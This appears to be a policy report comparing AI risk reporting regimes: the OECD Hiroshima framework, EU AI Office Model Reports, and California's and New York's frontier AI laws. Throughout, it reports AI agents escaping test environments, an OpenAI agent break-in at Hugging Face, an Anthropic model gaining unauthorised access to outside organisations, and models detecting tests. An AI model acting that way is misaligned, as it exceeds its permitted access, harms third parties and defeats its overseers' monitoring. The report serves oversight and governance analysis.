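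Tick boxes make companies' answers easier to compare, but they do not show how thorough a measure is or whether it works. A company that hired a consultant for two days and one that gave a specialist team three months can both tick the box for independent red-teaming. A company can also honestly tick the box for isolated test environments when its models are able to break out of them, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

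Readers should learn more from the answers to two of the new free-text questions. The first asks at what thresholds an organisation considers a severe risk "unreasonable", though those without formal thresholds may describe their decision criteria instead. The second asks who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence they need, who signs off and which safeguards must be in place. A full answer to the second would identify who can delay a launch, which SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra could not do.

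Version 2.0 also covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, using tools such as a web browser or a company database. An organisation that develops or deploys agents indicates which controls it has: limits on what an agent may do, human approval or interruption, monitoring, and logs of the agent's actions. The organisation can also tick "Not currently implemented".

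### The 2026 reports

Organisations submitted 31 reports in the new round between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's 23 November blog post *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD published all 31 on 2 October, and four more followed in November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again, and the Canadian model developer Cohere reported for the first time. Nine of the 31 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency, up from none in 2025. No Chinese company reported in either year.

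The OECD plans a full analysis of reports submitted by 15 January 2027, having first set a cut-off of 1 September 2026. For now the most detailed results concern agents, in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a post of 1 December. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, on scales ranging from a few internal research agents to agent features in thousands of product releases. Among those 26:

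- 20 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents;
- 16 (62%) describe how they include agents in risk management over a system's whole life;
- 8 (31%) describe assessing the whole system around the model, including its tools, data, memory and connections to other systems.

The last figure is low, which matters because an agent's risk depends heavily on which systems it can reach. A model that can only read a company's calendar can do limited harm by mistake, but the same model with access to the payments system can send money to the wrong account, and no test of the model alone would show the difference. Company size does not seem to be the obstacle, since one of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees, which examines each AI tool for the systems it can reach and "what it could do without human action".

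The percentages count only what organisations mentioned, so the other 18 may still consider the systems around their agents. The 31 organisations volunteered to report, and they probably take risk management more seriously than those that did not. The totals also give each organisation equal weight, whether it is Microsoft or a school. An official worried about frontier models would learn more from reading four or five of the reports than from the totals.

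### Arguments over its value

Supporters say that answering the questions is useful in itself. To answer them, a company has to find out what its security, legal, research and product teams each do, and it may discover that nobody is responsible for some risk. Participants told Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that the process had helped them internally, and Bogen and colleagues think it can clarify responsibilities and bring scattered policies together. This is plausible, particularly for small firms that had documented little before. But the evidence comes mostly from organisations that chose to take part, and better coordination does not by itself make a model safer.

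International companies also like having a single format, because they would rather describe their practices once than separately for each country. The American software company Salesforce argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the framework makes AI governance less fragmented. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* explains that a developer can also reuse much of the evidence it has prepared for EU law in its report. The framework saves only paperwork, because the OECD states that a report does not count as compliance with any other scheme.

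Comparable answers would help business customers choose between suppliers and let companies learn from one another. Answers in the first round were hard to compare, and version 2.0 should improve this. Companies with strong practices want the difference to be visible, but those with gaps may not. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and met objections when they proposed scoring or ranking the reports.

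Critics' most basic complaint is that companies write the reports about themselves. One reply is that a false public statement is risky, because staff and customers may contradict it and the OECD can remove the company from its list. This reply is much stronger for claims outsiders can check, such as whether a company publishes system cards, than for claims about what happens inside the company, which most of the questionnaire covers. Bogen and colleagues suggest that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, when, and with what findings, but Version 2.0 has no field for this.

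Critics also complain that the reports contain few results for particular models. Defenders can fairly answer that the framework was never meant to supply them, since developers already publish system cards and the form has a place for links to such documents. Still, a government cannot judge an upcoming model from these reports alone. The yearly schedule is also a problem. OpenAI's latest report appeared on 2 October 2026, less than seven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and the next is not due until the autumn of 2027.

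Companies face few consequences for not reporting. Meta and xAI filed no report in the first year. More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to complete the new form, but by late November only about 20 of them were on the OECD's list of 2026 reports. The French developer Mistral AI was missing, and so was Amazon, whose last report dated from October 2025. Some of the missing companies may still file before the January cut-off.

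Penalties might drive volunteers away, so Bogen and colleagues propose rewards, such as governments counting a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems. They also want more publicity for the framework, since about half of their survey respondents had heard of it but didn't know it in detail. But publicity alone will not be enough, because even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped the OECD develop the framework, fewer than half filed a report in the first round.

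## Model reports filed with the European AI Office

The EU's AI Act carries heavier penalties than the Hiroshima framework, under which a company that doesn't take part risks little more than losing its place on a list. Companies that neglect their duties under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The main document in the EU process is the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

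The process is based on Article 55 of the AI Act and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code, which independent experts wrote at the Commission's request, describes in detail one way to meet those duties. The relevant chapter is Safety and Security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Markus Anderljung, one of its vice-chairs, had also worked on Kolt and colleagues' reporting proposal.

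A systemic risk comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Companies that sign the chapter must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems (those in sensitive uses such as hiring) to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.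 While the bill was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over the developers of these models. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, so the same officials supervise ChatGPT and the model behind it.

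### From the first notice to release

Under Article 52 of the Act, a company has two weeks to notify the Commission after it learns that a training run will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the notice may arrive while training is still under way. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation, but it has to persuade the Commission.

The next document is a Safety and Security Framework, which resembles OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and covers the company's general practice. The chapter, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the company to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its future models will pass the highest tier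 reached so far.

Before releasing a model, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities, the model is later improved or users evade its safeguards. If they are not, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It may release the model only once it has judged the risks acceptable. It then gives the AI Office the Model Report.

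| Step | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | Two weeks after the company knows the model will meet the threshold | 15 March 2027 |
| Company approves its framework | Four weeks after the notice, and at least two weeks before release | 12 April |
| AI Office gets the framework | Five business days after approval | 19 April |
| AI Office gets the Model Report | By release | 1 June |
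| AI Office gets the full report, if the company may delay it | 15 business days later | 22 June |
| Updated Model Report | Every six months for the company's most capable models | 1 December |
| Company reassesses its framework | 12 months after release, or sooner if problems arise | 1 June 2028 |

The Act sets only the first deadline, and the others are commitments in the Code. An established developer will usually have a framework already and only need to keep it up to date.

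The company needs no approval before release, so it can launch on 1 June even if no one at the AI Office has read the Model Report. In this example, officials have the company's general framework for six weeks before the launch, but they may not see the evidence about the model itself until launch day.

### What the Model Report contains

| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Model description | Architecture, training method and data; capabilities and tendencies; current and expected uses; the different versions; the principles the model should follow, and its system prompt (standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins) |
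| Reasons for accepting the risk | A detailed justification, with safety margins; foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold; how the company reached its decision |
| Risk assessment | How the company identified the risks; how likely and how severe it thinks they are; a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out |
| Evaluation results | All results that help explain the risks; how testers ran and scored each test and drew out the model's abilities; human scores for comparison, where applicable; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test |
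| Outside evaluation | Available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers; what access they had; why the company chose those evaluators, or why it used none |
| Safeguards | Safety measures and their limitations; security measures and the attackers they should stop; plans for the next six months |
| Changes to the risk picture | Developments that affect risk more widely, such as a much more efficient architecture, or model reasoning that people find harder to read |

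Anthropic's public account of how it tested Mythos 5.2 for biological risk omits details such as the threshold score. A full Model Report should fill several of these gaps, because the Code requires measurable tiers and an explanation of the margin. Anthropic has signed the Code, so if it released the model in Europe on 9 November, the AI Office should have had the full report by 30 November, even with the longest permitted delay. Some gaps could remain, because the Code suggests studies of how much a model helps people but does not require a control group working without the model.

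The random samples let officials see the work behind a score, but five is a small number. If something went wrong in one test run out of ten, for instance because the model detected that it was being tested, five random samples would have a 41% chance of including an example (1 − 0.9^5). Officials would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more, though it may not know which tests to examine more closely.

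Perhaps the most useful part of a model report is the list of conditions under which the company's justification would fail. A company might write, for example, that its justification depends on users being unable to switch off a particular filter. If someone later switches it off, the company has to update its report and cannot easily claim that the filter never mattered.

Like reports under the Biden order, the report also covers future development. Its six-month plans describe how the company intends to develop the model further and how its successors may differ in ability.

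The public sees much less than the AI Office does. A signatory publishes a summary of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The full report is confidential, so former employees, competitors and researchers who might spot an error normally can't read it.

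### When a company may leave out outside evaluators

Under the Code, the company's own staff and outside evaluators both test the model for systemic risks. The outside evaluators must not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop the AI Office held on what this should mean in practice.

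A signatory may go without outside evaluators in two situations, one of which is that it looked for qualified evaluators early enough but could not appoint any. In that case, it must treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called a safe reference model. The comparison applies to each risk separately, so a company might skip outside testing for manipulation but still need it for cyberattacks. This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely cover a new flagship, which will usually be more capable than the company's earlier models.

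A weakness of the exception is that the reference model may never have been assessed under the Code. An earlier model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report, but it can also serve if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The company must know the older model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable, but the company again judges this itself.

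Signatories also give independent evaluators free access after a model's release to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. This access can reveal weaknesses like the one SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators who follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws can publish their findings, and the company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

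### Shorter reports, delays and updates

Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may give less detail in a Model Report if they lack the staff to provide more. All signatories may refer to documents the AI Office already has, and may cover several models in one report if readers could not understand the assessment of one without the others. Signatories may black out passages only where national security law requires it.

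A company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report needs to contain only two of the seven parts: the reasons for accepting the risk and the changes in the risks. For the first three weeks after release, officials may therefore lack most of the evidence for the company's argument, including the test results, the samples and the outside evaluators' reports.

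The company must also update its report if there are reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk has been seriously weakened. Such grounds include a serious incident or near miss, new tools that increase what the model can do, and better test methods that show the old results to be wrong. If the company changes the model itself, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them, and then five business days to submit the updated report. Serious incidents also require a separate report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

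Developers can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe or safer. Flagship models may seldom last long enough to need an update, so officials will more often read new reports than updated ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased in August 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

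### Who signed, and what the others must show

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

Developers that refuse to sign the Code of Practice keep all their legal duties. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, they can show by other means that they comply with the Act. The Act requires these to be "alternative adequate means", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggested that a company could compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the differences. It also warned that companies that had not signed might receive more requests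 for information.

The practical difference is mainly timing. The Act requires every developer of such a model to keep technical documentation, including test results, and to provide it when the AI Office asks. The duty to file a Model Report at release comes only from the Code. So when Meta trains a model above the threshold, the Commission should learn that the model exists, but it may have to request the evidence that OpenAI would send automatically.

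The Code gives signatories a more predictable way to satisfy the Commission. If a signatory breaks a commitment in the Code, the Commission can fine it only after showing that it also broke the Act, for example by failing to assess a systemic risk properly.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

All the powers in this table apply from 2 August 2026, though developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

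| Power | When the Commission can use it | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether a developer complies with the Act | Yes, from 24 August |
| Evaluate the model, with access to it and if necessary to its source code | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
| Require corrections or new safeguards | To secure compliance, or if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk | None |
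| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary and appropriate | None |
| Fine the developer | For breaking the Act, giving false or incomplete information, refusing access or ignoring a required measure | None |

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies in the EU, had found the supervision "very cooperative" before these requests. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it find what a company has left out of its report.

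The AI Office's requests became more pointed in October, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of model use. The requests concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

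According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission may open formal investigations next. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them that month or in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

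It is uncertain whether these cases would succeed, because both incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act applied. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, its powers will be much weaker before a model's release than after.

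The inquiry also provides little evidence of how well Model Reports work, because it began with incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves. There is no public example of the AI Office finding a problem in a Model Report and making a developer fix it. Such a case could have happened without outsiders hearing of it, since the reports and much of the contact with developers are confidential.

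### How close the process comes to a review

The EU process has much of what a pre-deployment review would need. Outside specialists should test the model, the company has to defend its decision in writing, and officials can demand the underlying results and order the model off the market. A company with many European customers has good reason to deal with officials' concerns before a launch, and a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Some informal review may therefore already happen.

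Neither the Act nor the Code requires officials to examine a model before its release, or gives them a fixed period to do so. The company defines its own risk tiers, chooses the outside evaluators and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about computation and test results.

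This would take more people than the AI Office has. When its enforcement powers began, it employed 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter recommended that the safety unit alone grow to 100 staff, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text. They had written the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to between five and 15 companies, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computation threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or concentrates on the most capable models, officials may have too many reports to read any closely.

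Staff can do little about the timetable, however. OpenAI had time to repair the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra because SecureBio reported it 18 days before release. If the first warning had come in a Model Report on launch day or three weeks later, the AI Office could have demanded a repair only after customers were using the model. Moving the deadline to a few weeks before release would let officials object in time, even without the power to approve releases. Developers would have to finish their assessments earlier or launch later. The Code allows late reports as a way to "facilitate" releases, which shows how much weight its drafters gave to avoiding such delays.

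## Published reports required by California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, lets a company in the state wait until release day to report on a model, as the EU Code does. The main difference is that the company must publish a shorter report on its own website, while signatories of the Code send their evidence to officials and may keep most of it from everyone else. New York will require much the same as California from January 2027.

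SB 53 was California's second attempt at such a law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts to propose a policy instead. SB 53 follows the recommendations they published in June 2025. A committee of the California State Assembly (2025) described the bill as "very light-touch". Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for good-faith statements. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

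### Who has to publish

The Act has two tiers of developer, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a small laboratory controlled by a large company is in the upper tier. An independent company with revenue of $300 million in 2027 and $900 million in 2028 would take on the heavier duties only in 2029, since the test uses the previous year's revenue.

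Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about each new model, but only large developers have to publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. The clause on civil penalties also applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that neglects its duties does not face the Act's fines.

The framework and the summaries deal with "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

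- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include the manipulation of large populations, which signatories of the EU Code must assess. The definition also would not cover a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations, however many of them it harmed.

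### The safety framework

A large developer has to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
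5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that staff carry out these procedures;
10. managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

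The Act lists the subjects a developer must address but lets each company set its own standards. One developer might set its biological threshold at helping a novice make a known pathogen, and another at helping an expert design a new one. Both would meet the requirement to describe their thresholds, but the second could develop much more capable models before it had to act.

Companies also control when some of their duties begin. Under the sixth item, each developer states its own threshold for how much a model has to change before the public gets a new report. This matters when a company releases several versions of a model in a year.

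A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It can therefore weaken a promise if it gives a reason, and the public may not learn of the change for up to a month.

### What the transparency report contains

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Most of this information would appear on an ordinary product page.

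Large developers must add four summaries to their reports. They can put all the required information in a system card instead of writing a separate document. Giving outside evaluators temporary access to a model does not count as releasing it, so the evaluators can test it before the developer publishes its report.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 shows how much the four summaries can leave out. The middle column draws on OpenAI's system card and launch announcement, SecureBio's report and Mowshowitz's review.

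| Summary required | Published about GPT-6.2 Astra | What a company may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Biology tests, sorted by whether they bear on the High or the Critical threshold | The number of attempts; the tools available; whether safeguards were on |
| Results of the assessments | Critical for cybersecurity; High for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | How far the model is from the next threshold |
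| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | SecureBio tested four variants over three weeks | The evaluators' findings |
| Other steps under the framework | What OpenAI called its strongest safeguards yet | Evidence that the safeguards work |

The public knows about the fault in the model's refusals because SecureBio published its own report. For the third summary, the Act requires developers to state only how far outsiders took part, so a developer could comply by saying that none did. Anthropic did not give the score at which Mythos 5.2 would have reached its second biological threshold, but this would probably also comply, since the company summarised its assessment and the result.

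A Californian report is less detailed than a Model Report, but many more people can look for errors in it.

### What a company may black out

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

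These grounds for redaction are wider than those in the EU Code, which allows redaction only where national security law requires it. The wider grounds are reasonable because anyone can read a Californian report, including people who might misuse it. But the company decides what counts as its trade secret without needing an official's agreement.

A company may seldom need to redact anything in a transparency report. Because the law requires summaries, the company can usually leave out an awkward detail when it writes them, without the visible gap that a redaction would leave.

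### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendments replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. The final text from the New York State Senate repeats a long sentence from California's legislative findings, with one "but" changed to "and".

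The RAISE Act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York. It uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and lawmakers dropped an earlier condition that the computation also cost more than $100 million. It also uses California's $500 million revenue threshold to define large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law firm Davis Polk explains that, as in California, the law has two tiers, and large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks. New York also has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

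New York's law differs from California's mainly in supervision. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and the attorney general will enforce it. Large developers will file disclosure statements with the office and pay towards its costs, according to the bill summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

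| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Supervision | No dedicated office; the Office of Emergency Services receives confidential reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Filing by large developers | No general disclosure statement | Disclosure statement, and payments towards the office's costs |
| Changes to the rules | The Department of Technology recommends new definitions to the Legislature every year | The Act includes authority to make rules |
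| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The confidential reports in the table cover incidents and internal use, on which both states have further rules.

New York's arrangement should make a missing report easier to notice, because the office that receives statements from large developers has a list of the companies it expects to hear from and staff whose job is to read the statements. In California, someone has to notice that a company has released a frontier model without the right document. New York's penalties are higher than California's for repeated violations, but before the amendments they were ten times as high, at $10 million and $30 million.

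### When a report is false or missing

In California, only the attorney general can sue for the Act's penalties. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. A court sets the penalty according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not define what counts as one violation, so lawyers could argue over whether a report that lacks three of the four summaries breaks the law once or three times.

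Either way, the sums are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's 3% limit is $300 million, 300 times California's limit for one violation.

The ban on false statements covers anything "materially false or misleading" that a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the required documents, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. A company escapes liability if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed its test environment was secure but had never checked might meet only the first condition.

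The attorney general first has to find out that a statement is false. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers. A developer may not prevent employees responsible for handling critical safety risks from telling the attorney general that they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the Act, or punish them for doing so. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained.

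Outsiders can also compare what a company publishes with what it does. In February 2026, less than six weeks after the Act took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI disputed the claim. The group could not ask a court for the Act's penalties.

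### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving its AI agents. The suit is mainly about the company's testing and what it told the public about that testing. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and broke its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

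The last allegation closely resembles a breach of SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its published framework, including the part on internal use. But the complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the community. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 also leaves remedies under existing law intact, so Bonta did not have to choose between SB 53 and the other laws.

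The older laws have advantages for the state. SB 53's false-statement rule concerns catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that a break-in at a software platform was never likely to injure 50 people or cost $1 billion. An unfair competition claim doesn't require catastrophic risk. The older laws also offer broader remedies. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, while Bonta is asking for an injunction and for abatement, a court order to end the danger.

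If Bonta's account is true, the case also shows that even an official with the power to demand documents can have trouble getting information that a company has not published. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Bonta says that the company refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of repeated obstruction.

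Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, citing many of the same incidents.

### Whether a company's own promise can bind it

The main objection to both states' laws is that a company can publish a report without anyone examining the model and can set the standard by which others judge it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and finds that it aligns with them only partially or vaguely. It also questions whether a law that relies on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

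Supporters reply that the law makes a public promise enforceable. The White House commitments that companies signed in 2023 carried no legal penalty for breaking them. A large developer that breaks its framework now risks a lawsuit, and if it drops a promise, it must publish and explain the change. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* argues that SB 53 turns abstract debates about safety into a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. ARI criticizes the law but accepts that it holds companies to their own commitments.

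How easily a promise can be enforced depends on its wording. If a company writes that an outside group will test every model with dangerous cyber capabilities before release, and then releases one untested, the breach is easy to prove. If it writes that it uses outside testers "where appropriate", it can hardly break the promise. OpenAI's rule that a model rated High needs "sufficient" safeguards before release falls between these, because the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the safeguards were insufficient. A company's lawyers have good reason to prefer vaguer wording, since the Act penalises broken promises more clearly than weak ones.

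In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach. They argue that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to fix detailed rules now, and that companies have much of the necessary expertise. They conclude that the law should let companies design their own precautions, make them disclose the evidence, and let government bodies check it. But they leave open how much detail frameworks must contain, and say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another California's Office of Emergency Services.

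In 2026 California also enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An auditor could tell the public whether a company had kept the promises in its framework, but would need a standard the company had not written to judge whether those promises were strict enough.

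## Reports on incidents and on models still in internal use

California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report are both due when a company releases a model, so a company need not file either for a model it never releases. One such model did most of the damage in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never planned to release.

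A reviewer who checked only the finished product could also have missed the danger. OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at cyberattacks, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. After the break-in, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the computer systems around it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

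*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta and Google, along with OpenAI, among the developers whose agents have escaped their test environments.

### Who reported the break-in, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
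| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to unusual activity in a cyber evaluation; they let it continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shuts the service down | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops them |
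| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

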